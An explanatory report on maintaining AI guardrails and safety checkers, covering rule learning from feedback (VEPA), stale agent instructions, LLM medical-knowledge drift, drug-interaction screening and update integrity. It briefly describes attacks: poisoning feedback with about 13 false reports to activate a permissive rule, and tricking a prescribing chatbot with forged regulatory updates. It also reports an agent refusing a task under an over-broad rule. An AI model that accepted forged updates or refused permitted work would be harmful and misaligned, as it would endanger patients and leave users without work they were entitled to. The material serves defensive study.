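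The final robot score may be too high. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on separate recordings, but a recall of 0.327 with 35 misses implies 52 unsafe recordings, which is every unsafe robot recording they had. In another experiment, they set aside 30% of the tasks from the start, and F1 on those was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. These scores are probably better guides to how the rules would do on new tasks.

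AutoSpec can combine only the tests in its library, so its rules can't cover a danger that none of those tests detects. It also judges an edit mainly by overall F1, so an edit that fixes ten wrong decisions but makes three correct ones wrong can look like a clear improvement, even if those three were the most important.

### Conflicts and regressions in VEPA

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, count repaired and broken decisions separately. Their guardrail starts with no rules. A language model first converts each agent action into a record with eight fields: the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each field holds values from a fixed list. For example, the sensitivity of the data might be "public" or "confidential", and the model enters "unknown" if it can't determine the value. A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision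 to allow or refuse. If no rule matches, VEPA makes no decision, and a language model can decide instead.

The scope of a rule is the set of all events that meet its conditions. Nguyen and colleagues use it to define two ways in which an update can go wrong:

- Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and their scopes overlap, meaning that at least one possible event meets the conditions of both.
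- An update causes a regression on a labelled case if the old rules decided the case correctly and the new rules do not. Leaving the case undecided counts as a regression too.

Suppose a company's guardrail has one rule, which forbids sending confidential data to anyone outside the company. The guardrail blocks a manager-approved transfer of the accounts to the company's auditor, and a reviewer marks this as a mistake. The language model proposes a second rule that allows any transfer a manager has approved. The two rules conflict because both apply to the auditor transfer.

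The model could remove the conflict by limiting the first rule to transfers without approval. But suppose the guardrail had once correctly blocked a transfer of customer records to an advertising firm, although a manager had approved it. The revised rules would allow that transfer, which is a regression. A better edit would refuse all transfers of confidential data to outsiders except approved transfers to the auditor. This would correct the mistake and still block the transfer to the advertising firm.

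Because the fields have a limited number of values, software can check for every combination that would trigger two opposing rules, including combinations that have never occurred. But it can check for regressions only in cases that people have already labelled.

### Choosing an update

After each round of feedback, the language model receives the mistakes to repair and a set of correct decisions to preserve. It proposes up to 30 updates, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A program rejects any update with a malformed or conflicting rule and returns an example of the conflict, so the model can avoid it next time.

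The program allows some regressions, because an update that repairs many serious mistakes may be worth a few new ones. It gives each update two scores between 0 and 1, one for repairing mistakes and one for preserving correct decisions. It discards an update if another does at least as well on both scores and better on one. It then picks the remaining update whose lower score is highest. An update that scores 0.80 for repairs and 0.85 for preservation would therefore beat one that scores 0.95 and 0.70.

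A new rule in the chosen update doesn't take effect immediately. VEPA first counts the labelled cases within its scope that agree and disagree with its decision, and estimates how often it would be wrong. If n cases agree and none disagrees, the estimate is:

estimated error rate = 1 − 0.5^(1/(n + 1))

This gives 5.2% for 12 cases and 4.8% for 13. The limit is 5%, so a rule needs 13 supporting cases to become active. It needs about 32 if one case contradicts it and about 51 if two do. A rule can become inactive again if later feedback contradicts it.

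These counts include the cases that prompted the rule, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only feedback received after the rule was created, although rules would then take longer to become active.

### How well VEPA worked

The researchers tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks, ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. The guardrail judged a batch of new cases, received the right answers for half of them, and updated its rules before the next batch. The comparison included LiSA, which several of the same researchers had developed, and AGrail, which keeps a safety checklist in plain language. It also included two older programs that learn rules from data, RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree. The results on a mixture of all three benchmarks were:

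| Method | Final F1 | Correct decisions that later became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA also scored highest on each benchmark, with 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety (0.02 above the next best method) and 0.76 on ATBench (0.09 above the next best).

The F1 scores cover only cases for which VEPA had an active rule. By the last round, these made up 80% to 89% of cases in the separate tests. The other methods' scores cover the same cases, but limiting the comparison this way probably still favours VEPA, because its rules become active only where it has plenty of consistent evidence. In a further test on all the cases, a language model decided those that VEPA's rules did not cover, and this combination also did best.

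The check for malformed and conflicting rules contributed most. Without it, F1 fell by 0.13, compared with 0.03 without the evidence requirement.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested VEPA with 10% of the feedback labels reversed at random. VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. They conclude that VEPA is more robust to errors, but its score fell the most compared with the mixed test above, by about 0.05, against 0.04 for LiSA and 0.01 for AGrail. This suggests that VEPA did better because it started from a higher score, though the comparison is rough because the two tests may not have covered the same cases. In another test, they put all the false labels on cases of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83 and the best alternative 0.81.

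A determined attacker could do more damage than these random errors. If nobody else had reported on a type of action, 13 matching false reports could activate a rule that allows it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about guardrails that train on newly discovered attacks. Better detection today does not prove that the training examples were safe to use.

One protection is to let people approve each change. Uber's guardrail for its customer-facing agents, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), has lists of requests to allow and to block. Errors and new attacks lead to an investigation but never change the lists automatically. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework in which an expert explains in ordinary language what an agent got wrong, and a language model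 drafts a correction rule. Software then tests the rule on a sample of other cases and narrows it if it affects any it shouldn't. The expert sees the result before the rule takes effect, and the software backs up the old rules so staff can undo the change.

### What feedback cannot teach

VEPA's method assumes that the right answer to a case stays the same. This held in the experiments because every recorded case had one fixed label. But company policies and contracts change, and old feedback can then interfere with correct answers.

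Suppose a company lets its staff send confidential designs to a partner firm, and VEPA has used 40 labelled cases to learn a rule that allows this. The contract ends on 1 June, so the guardrail should now refuse. If none of the eight fields shows whether the contract is in force, transfers before and after that date look identical. Two reports of the new mistake are enough to deactivate the old rule, since a rule with two contradictions needs about 51 supporting cases. But VEPA also checks the new "refuse" rule against all past labels, and the 40 old ones contradict it, so by the same formula it would need roughly 770 supporting cases to become active. Until then, a language model makes the decision, and it may have no information about the contract.

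The company could avoid this by removing the 40 old labels when the contract ends, much as the shop with the new refund limit has to change its old tests.

Language models can also keep a rule after it stops applying. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tested three models that kept notes on how a simulated business system behaved, including a rule that changed one field whenever certain others changed. After the system dropped this rule, each model edited the fields that used to trigger it, and nothing happened. Each also read a list of active rules that no longer included it. All three still kept the rule in their notes with full confidence. The models had to explain unexpected values, but nothing prompted them to investigate when an expected change did not appear.

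A new sanction or drug warning is even harder to learn from feedback, because the guardrail's decisions look right until somebody checks the official source. When the American government added two MidFirst Bank customers to its sanctions list, their next payments looked ordinary. A reviewer without the new list would have marked the decision to allow them as correct, and the guardrail would have learned to allow more of them.

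Requiring evidence is also a problem for rules that must work from the first case. Waiting for 13 cases is reasonable for a general rule about confidential data, but a bank must stop the first payment to a sanctioned person. Feedback is therefore better for teaching a guardrail general patterns, while names, codes and limits still have to come from official sources. VEPA's fields are also fixed, so if a new danger depends on a detail that no field records, people have to add the field before VEPA can learn a rule about it.

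### Looking for stale text directly

An operator can search for outdated statements instead of waiting for mistakes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested this on a private collection of files about job applications, language study and deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited the files every day, guided by shared written rules and some automatic checks. Over about six weeks in September and October 2026, the study recorded 118 agent failures. Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48, but 35 of these came from a single day when language models audited all the files. Without that day, the count would be 13 out of 83.

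Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for one kind of stale statement, such as a check on files that should change together, another kind appeared within one to nine days. Later kinds included wrong counts and references to scripts by their old names.

To measure how much an audit finds, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy of the files that contained 47 known stale statements and planted 20 more errors. Three Claude models each audited the copy three times:

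| Model | Average share of the 47 stale statements found | Average share of the 20 planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Opus delegated much of the reading to Haiku, which may explain why it found fewer of the real errors than Sonnet. At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct, so checking them would waste little time. The audits also found nine stale statements that were not on the list of 47 known problems. But a report of no errors is much less reliable, because a single audit by the best model missed half of the known problems. Repeating the audit helped somewhat, since Sonnet's three audits together found 30 of the 47, but all nine audits missed the same 12.

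Real audits might find even less, because 22 of the 47 known statements came from an earlier audit by a language model. The planted errors were easier to find than the known statements, so an operator who tested an audit only with planted errors would overestimate how much it finds.

The audits were best at finding wrong statements that another current file contradicted. Together, they found 30 of these 37 statements, but two of the five that could be shown wrong only from the history of changes. An audit of the shop's guardrail would therefore probably find the outdated refund limit, but only if it also had access to the current policy.

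Separating rules from facts also helps. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents follow outdated instruction files even when the code contradicts them. The paper distinguishes between an order, such as "Run the tests before you commit", and a description of the code, which an agent can check. The same distinction applies to a refund policy. "Refuse refunds after the time limit" is the company's decision, while "the time limit is 30 days" is a fact that software can compare with the current policy.

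### Are old rules still needed?

Rules also accumulate. In the same case study, they grew from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366 in under three weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi manually cut them by about a third, but they soon began to grow again. Some had been written to prevent mistakes by older models, so they might be unnecessary for newer ones.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated five tasks that had once gone wrong. Each task had two copies of the files, one from just before the task's fix and one with only that fix added. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times in each copy.

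Only one of the five old failures came back. When the agent added a file of instructions for a new task, it left outdated totals elsewhere in all three attempts without the fix, a program that compared the totals with the actual files. The program prevented the error in both attempts that the agent completed with it. In three other tasks, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix. The agent refused the fifth task because another rule required it to avoid side projects near a deadline.

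These results provide little evidence about whether written rules are still needed. Only one of the three tasks without failures removed a written rule. That rule required agents to read the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and Sonnet did so without it. In the second task, both copies kept a written ban on em dashes. In the third, the agent never tried the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block.

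Three attempts are also very few, since a failure that happens half the time has a one-in-eight chance of not appearing in any of them. The original mistakes had happened with other models, and the new instructions may have left out whatever triggered them. All the data came from one collection of files, and the person who maintained it also chose the tasks and judged the results. The study concerned coding agents, so it can't show how quickly the rules of a safety guardrail go out of date. But all 30 attempts took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so an operator could afford many more each time it changes models.

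*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) shows that the same method can be dangerous when applied to a safety rule. In one example, a rule requires everyone in a home to consent before an agent streams video from the living-room camera. If everyone has consented in every test, the agent does equally well without the rule, so the rule looks unnecessary.

They took 12 sets of instructions for agents that control devices and deleted every instruction that an agent could lose without failing more authorized tasks. This removed more than 94% of the instructions. They then repeated the requests with a necessary condition missing, such as consent. Each model faced 108 of these unauthorized requests:

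| Model | Unauthorized actions with all instructions | Unauthorized actions after the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 |

Zhan and colleagues propose that maintainers delete instructions only if the agent passes two tests. Its completion rate for authorized tasks must fall by no more than ten percentage points, and it must carry out no unauthorized tasks. When the researchers moved the conditions from the instructions to a separate checker, the checker stopped every unauthorized action, but GPT-5.6-sol completed too few authorized tasks to pass the first test.

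Counting how often a rule applies doesn't show whether it is still needed either. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) estimates that only about a quarter of later changes to the relevant files needed a given rule for coding agents, so a few recent tasks could easily include none that need it. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues plan to have Agent Gym mark rules for review if they have matched no cases for a certain time. Such a rule may be obsolete, or perhaps nobody has yet tried what it forbids. Before deleting it, a reviewer should run a test case that breaks the rule and check whether anything else blocks that case.

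## Language models as checkers and as sources of updates

Language models learn from text that includes drug labels, treatment guidelines and laws, so an operator might hope to ask a model about a drug pair instead of paying for an interaction table. More modestly, the operator could keep the table and use a model to find and draft updates. Most tests of either idea come from medicine, where official guidance changes often and researchers can compare a model's answers with dated documents.

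### Old and new versions of the same fact

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. In March, the regulator raised the warning on Brenavil and Teldizole from minor to severe. A model with a January cutoff has no information about this change unless somebody gives it the new label. The training text of a model with a June cutoff may include the new warning, but it also includes years of older pages that list the interaction as minor. Updating a table replaces the old grade with the new one, but training on newer text doesn't reliably erase what the model learned from older text. The model may therefore give either grade, depending on how the question is worded.

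In 2025 a European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this case and warns that a model with outdated knowledge could still recommend treatments that guidelines no longer support.

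The training cutoff is only a rough guide to how current a model's information is. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text because fewer people have cited it. A model can also appear more current than it is. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release, partly because new guidelines repeat much of the old ones. Tests for outdated information therefore need to cover the recommendations that changed.

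Training text also covers some facts better than others. According to *LABEL* (2026), general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, which are what a safety checker mainly needs. Official American labels don't have this imbalance.

### The DriftMed study

In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell current medical advice from outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines and wrote a contradictory version of each to stand in for outdated advice, for instance by changing an age limit or replacing one treatment with another. A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, 4,290 in total, some of which included a distraction such as the patient's self-diagnosis.

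Seven models had to accept or reject the advice in each scenario. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. The average of these two rates, about 65%, was the highest of the seven, but a model that accepted everything would have scored 50%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92% of the current advice and rejected 28% of the outdated advice. A small Mistral model rejected the most outdated advice, 80%.

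The researchers also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict rate = pairs where the model accepts both versions / pairs where it accepts at least one

If a model accepts at least one version in 80 pairs and both versions in 40, its conflict rate is 0.5. The same Mistral model had the lowest rate, 0.34. Larger models did not consistently do better. The average rate for changes of treatment was 0.53.

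These figures don't measure how much outdated guidance the models remembered, because Wu and colleagues invented the outdated versions, and many of them had probably never been official advice. A model that accepted one may have been too ready to agree. Either way, the result is a problem for a checker, which has to reject bad advice.

Wu and colleagues then tried two remedies, retrieval and preference training. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question. Their collection held the 195 current recommendations, and the software added the right one for 92% of scenarios. In preference training, developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust its parameters to favour the better one. The researchers trained three small models this way until the models chose the current version in all 195 pairs.

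Retrieval made the models accept more of the current advice, but it made two small models contradict themselves more often. The conflict rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 0.45 to 0.70, perhaps because a passage on the same subject made the altered advice look supported. Its rate was 0.43 with preference training alone and 0.26 with preference training and retrieval together. The Mistral model's rate rose from 0.34 to 0.40 with retrieval alone and fell to 0.10 with both.

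The combination worked best for every model that received it. However, the scenarios covered the same 195 recommendations that the models had memorized, and Llama-3-8B still accepted contradictory advice in about a quarter of the pairs. An operator would also have to repeat the training whenever the guidance changed. Newer models have since replaced all seven models.

### Tests of newer models

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes in guidelines, which they found by comparing successive editions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

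The models also performed poorly on dates. In a smaller test, the researchers asked them whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. A model may have learned both versions without having learned when one replaced the other.

Search tools helped only sometimes. In that experiment, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with one set of tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the documents.

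*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so they did not have to search for it. The test covered 1,709 changes. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but included every important detail of the change for only 77.9%. Typical failures were leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of the recommendation.

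An incomplete answer isn't always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, mostly from the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They judged 144 answers incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence cut the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed the share of complete answers. GPT-5, another language model, extracted the changes and graded the answers, though its grades mostly matched the clinicians'.

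Writing a full recommendation is harder than deciding whether to block a prescription, so these percentages don't translate directly into a checker's error rate. But even the best model in this test sometimes gave wrong advice when the new guidance was included in its prompt, which a working table lookup would not do.

### Models compared with interaction databases

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three older models could find interactions without a reference table. Each list of four to six drugs contained one interacting pair, which the models found in 69% to 80% of lists. They missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that doctors should avoid entirely, and their answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The researchers took the correct answers from LexiDrug, the current name of the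 Lexicomp table, so a LexiDrug lookup would by definition have found every pair.

A model with access to medical literature does much better at recognizing interactions, but it may judge their danger differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared LexiDrug with ClinicalKey AI, a tool from Elsevier that retrieves passages from the company's medical library before it answers. The researchers asked both about 280 drug pairs. The two agreed in more than 99% of cases on the type of mechanism, meaning whether one drug changes the amount of the other in the body or the drugs' effects combine. Their advice differed much more:

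| Answer | ClinicalKey AI | LexiDrug |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Modify the treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Evidence graded as high | 85% | 23.5% |
| States how soon the effect appears | 276 pairs | 193 pairs |
| Names an alternative drug | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

ClinicalKey AI also rated many interactions as major that LexiDrug rated as moderate, and it almost never used "minor". Their advice differed most on certain cancer drugs taken with medicines that reduce stomach acid. These medicines can cut the cancer drug's absorption by about half, and ClinicalKey AI often advised against the combination. A guardrail that followed this advice could leave a patient with untreated stomach symptoms or a less effective cancer drug.

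The tool's evidence grades look unreliable. The researchers suspect that it treats a detailed article in a respected journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few patients. They also recorded whether the tool named an alternative drug, but did not check whether that drug was suitable.

LexiDrug is an imperfect standard, since conventional tables also disagree about severity. It was the most lenient of the three tables that Shareef and colleagues compared, so ClinicalKey AI might have seemed less strict if it had been compared with Micromedex. The ClinicalKey AI study also used pairs already known to interact, so it can't show how often the tool would flag a harmless pair.

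*MedGuardBench* (2026), a test for guardrails that check medication safety for individual patients, reports high false-alarm rates among models trained for the task. It also notes that a useless model could get a perfect score for naming the right danger by listing all 17 types for every patient.

Combining a model with stored facts seems more promising than using a model alone. Zhu and colleagues compared their prescription checker, which has both, with a hospital's rule-based checker that staff had maintained by hand for more than 20 years. About half of the older checker's alerts were correct, compared with 74.3% of the new checker's. A human pharmacist raised no false alarms but found only 45.9% of the problems.

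### Extracting updates from labels and guidelines

If the table stays, a model can still help fill it. *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a hospital database of how patients' genes affect their response to drugs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted 385 guideline entries by the action they called for: no action, a change of dose, a change of drug, monitoring for side effects, or something else. Each model classified every entry 20 times. Five pharmacists classified the same entries separately and then agreed on the right answers.

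GPT-4o was right for 93.5% of entries and Gemini for 92.7%. The two models' most frequent answers matched for 341 entries, and only one of those shared answers was wrong. If pharmacists had reviewed just the 44 disagreements, they would have avoided almost 89% of the work and missed one error. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that made up at least 60% of the 40 responses, left 11 entries to review but let two errors through. Running both models cost $0.76.

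The error both models made was on trimipramine, an antidepressant. The guideline recommends a different drug for some patients and a lower dose for others, depending on their genes. The models chose "change of dose", but the pharmacists chose "change of drug". Neither category is right for every patient, so the hospital would need separate rows for different genetic types. Nineteen of the 44 disagreements also involved advice that depends on how quickly a patient's body breaks down a drug.

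Hsu and colleagues gave the models short entries that pharmacists had already prepared. Finding out what has changed in the wider literature is much harder. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models with web search could update a 2021 German guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. The test took place in August 2025, two months before the official revision appeared with 30 substantial changes. With half credit for partial answers, OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.7%.

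To get a perfect score, the models would have had to guess some of the committee's judgments, so the test was harder than copying a published change. But the models also made errors that would matter in any reference table. They presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany, and they often overstated the evidence for new treatments. The draft from o4-mini-high cited 12 studies that don't exist.

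The same model did far better when the researchers named a study and asked for specific facts, such as the number of patients and the main result. It scored 99.2% across 80 well-known cancer studies. Knauer and colleagues conclude that models are useful for extracting facts and finding errors in guidelines, but that people should decide what the guidelines recommend.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of drug safety research, reports that models extract information well from American drug labels, but their performance depends on a consistent label format. Summaries of labels need careful checking because they can leave out critical warnings, and in an interaction table such an omission would be a missing row.

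People make mistakes in reference data as well, and models can help find them. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) describes software that extracted facts from millions of biomedical papers and compared them with databases compiled by hand. People then reviewed the disagreements. The software had sufficient coverage of 1,086 molecules in one database, and the reviewers judged 214 of these (19.7%) to be mislabelled.

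### Why an update needs an authenticated source

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes two opposite errors a model can make when it receives new text. It may keep using outdated information, or it may defer too readily to flawed text. Training a model to rely on new text reduces the first error but makes the model more likely to accept a forged update. The wording of a message doesn't show whether it is genuine, because a forger can copy a regulator's style.

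Security researchers got a public chatbot to accept false regulatory updates, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. Doctronic replied that renewals in the pilot must also pass eligibility rules and protocol checks, and that the pilot excludes controlled substances regardless of what appears in a conversation. The Utah Office of AI Policy reviewed the findings and concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

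The researchers did not test the pilot, so their result doesn't show that it would renew a dangerous prescription. They argue that weaknesses in the underlying system could matter if the safeguards failed. The state's conclusion is about typical users, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against someone trying to deceive them. The pilot's drug list and automatic checks will matter more in the second phase, when a practitioner no longer authorizes every request.

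People maintain that list outside any conversation with a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) reports that doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed it before the launch and had several riskier drugs removed. In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It also proposed that the system ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding and newly started drugs before each renewal.

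Software can verify where an update came from if the regulator publishing it adds a digital signature. The regulator uses a secret key, a long number that nobody else has, to calculate a code from the file. The operator's software then uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key made the code and that nobody has altered the file since. An ordinary checksum can't prove this, because a forger can calculate a new checksum for a false file.

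Like a checksum, a signature doesn't show that the contents are correct or current. Last year's table still has a valid signature, so the software must also check the date or version number.

### Letting a model propose and someone else confirm

The evidence supports using a model to propose changes but not to approve them. In the Brenavil example, ordinary software would download the new label and verify its signature. A model would then propose changing the grade from minor to severe and quote the sentence that supports the change. A pharmacist would compare that sentence with the proposed row before the table changed.

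Whether a person has to confirm each change depends on the source. A sanctions list consists of structured entries, so software can load an authenticated copy directly, and a model would only add another chance of error. A drug label is written in prose, which a model has to interpret. The label's signature proves that the regulator wrote it, but not that the model interpreted it correctly, so a person still has to check the interpretation.

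This review lengthens the propagation delay. For urgent warnings, an operator could show doctors the proposed warning, marked as unconfirmed, while a pharmacist checks it. The operator should wait for approval before removing a warning, because a mistaken removal would cause a silent miss.

Reviewers may also approve proposals out of habit, as users of Claude Code did with its permission requests. Reviewing only the cases where two models disagree would leave more time for each, but it would let through any error that both models make. Hsu and colleagues found one such error in 341 cases. At that rate, about 29 wrong entries would pass unreviewed in every 10,000 on which the models agreed, though this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error. An operator could have a pharmacist review every proposal that affects the most dangerous interactions, whether or not the models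 agree.

Reviewers also can't correct a change that no model proposes. In the lymphoma study, both models missed more than half of the changes, so asking a model what is new is a poor way to find updates. Ordinary software can compare each edition of an official document with the previous one and list every altered passage. A model can then help interpret the passages, and staff can see whether any still lack a decision.

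## What the cases share, and how to maintain a checker's data

The table compares nine failures from hospitals, aviation and banking, with the link in the supply chain where each fault entered.

| Case | Fault | Where it entered | How long it lasted | Who found it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | The drug got a new code and the rule kept the old one | Hospital | 3 years 3 months | A researcher giving a demonstration | Misses |
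| Lead-test alert | Somebody added two empty conditions to the rule | Hospital | 850 days | Researchers who graphed alert counts | Misses |
| Antiplatelet alert | A drug classification service returned empty classes | Service behind the rule | 19 days | Users | False alarms |
| Black Rock | The map lacked the island | Supplier's source maps | At least 3 years 8 months | A pilot | Miss |
| Rozo beacon at Cali | Chart and database used different codes | Data supplier | Unknown | Crash investigators | Neither (the crew chose the wrong beacon) |
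| British flight plans | Software confused two waypoints called DVL | Software manufacturer | Unnoticed through 15 million plans | The manufacturer, after the shutdown | False alarm that stopped every plan |
| Starling Bank | A setting skipped 3,049 of 3,088 names | Bank | 5 years 6 months | Compliance staff | Misses |
| MidFirst Bank | The bank thought monthly screening was daily | Between supplier and bank | 14 days for two customers | The supplier's next monthly screening | Misses |
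| Apple and SIS | "SIS DOO" did not match "SIS d.o.o." | Apple's screening tool | 2 years | Apple, after improving the tool | Miss |

Black Rock is the only case in which the facts were already wrong when the supplier received them. In the others, correct facts existed, but something between them and the decision failed, such as a code, a setting or a schedule. Finding an error in the data requires comparing it with the world or with another source, while finding a broken connection requires sending a case through the whole system and checking the result. The Brigham could have proofread its drug codes every week without learning that the amiodarone alert still used code 40.

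The table probably understates how common data errors are. Investigators can prove a connection fault by pointing to the correct entry that the checker failed to use. But if a commercial interaction table lacks a dangerous pair, they may have no agreed source to prove the omission.

Four of the nine faults arose inside the organisation that ran the checker, so better data from a supplier would not have prevented them. More frequent updates or screening would have helped only MidFirst. Routine tests did not reveal the fault in any of the six cases where a checker missed a danger.

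### How much faster updates help

For data that do go out of date, simple arithmetic shows what an operator gains by updating more often. Suppose an official list gains a entries a day and the operator refreshes its copy every I days. D is the rest of the propagation delay, meaning the days a change spends with the supplier or in the operator's own tests. A new entry waits D days until it is ready to load, then half a refresh interval on average:

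average number of missing entries = a × (D + I/2)

With two new entries a day and a one-day delay, refreshing the data every 14 days leaves an average of 2 × (1 + 7) = 16 entries missing, while refreshing it daily leaves three. The American sanctions list gained 178 people and organisations in July 2026, or 5.7 a day. At that rate, a bank with the same delay would lack about 46 entries on average if it refreshed its data every 14 days and about nine if it did so daily.

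The formula assumes that additions arrive at a steady average rate and that the refresh schedule is independent of them. A bank that refreshes whenever the list changes, as MidFirst now does, removes the I/2 term, leaving only D.

Entries also change after they are on the list. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of a copied database is current at a typical moment. They were studying search engines, which keep copies of web pages. If each entry changes at random λ times a year on average, the chance that it is still correct t years after a refresh is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over the whole refresh interval gives:

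share of entries that are current = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

This version assumes that the copy is fully current at the moment of each refresh. If the data are already D old when they arrive, the share has to be multiplied by e^(−λD). For entries that change once a year on average, the results are:

| Refresh interval | No delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 28 days | 96.3% | 88.7% |
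| 91 days | 88.5% | 81.5% |

For an operator with a 28-day refresh interval and a 30-day delay, removing the delay would raise the share of current entries from 88.7% to 96.3%, while refreshing daily would raise it only to 92.0%. As long as most entries are current, an extra day of delay does about as much harm as two extra days between refreshes. The operator should therefore find out how long changes wait elsewhere, for example with the supplier's editors, before paying for more frequent deliveries.

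Regular refreshes also keep the table more current than irregular ones, because the long gaps between irregular refreshes lower freshness more than the short gaps raise it. If staff update the table at random moments that average 28 days apart, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random refreshes gives an average freshness of 92.9%, instead of 96.3% with regular refreshes.

These percentages are based on the assumption that entries change independently and at the same average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina report that a model of random changes described real web pages well, based on more than four months of data from 270 sites. Medical guidelines are different because a committee may revise dozens of recommendations on one day. Many entries then go out of date together, although the long-run average may still be about right.

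The formula also gives every entry the same weight, although a stale entry about a lethal interaction matters far more than one about a mild interaction. And it assumes that the checker uses all the data it refreshes. Starling's software searched only 1.3% of the British list, and downloading the list more often would not have changed that.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An update can do damage, although the arithmetic counts every update as an improvement. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

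CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of attack. Attackers change their methods quickly, so the company sends descriptions of new attack patterns as data files, which take effect without a new version of the software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern the company introduced in February 2024. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20.

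The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern in use had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never tried to read the missing one. The 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard. But one pattern in the July file required a specific value in field 21. When the software tried to read that field, it read past the end of its list of values and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

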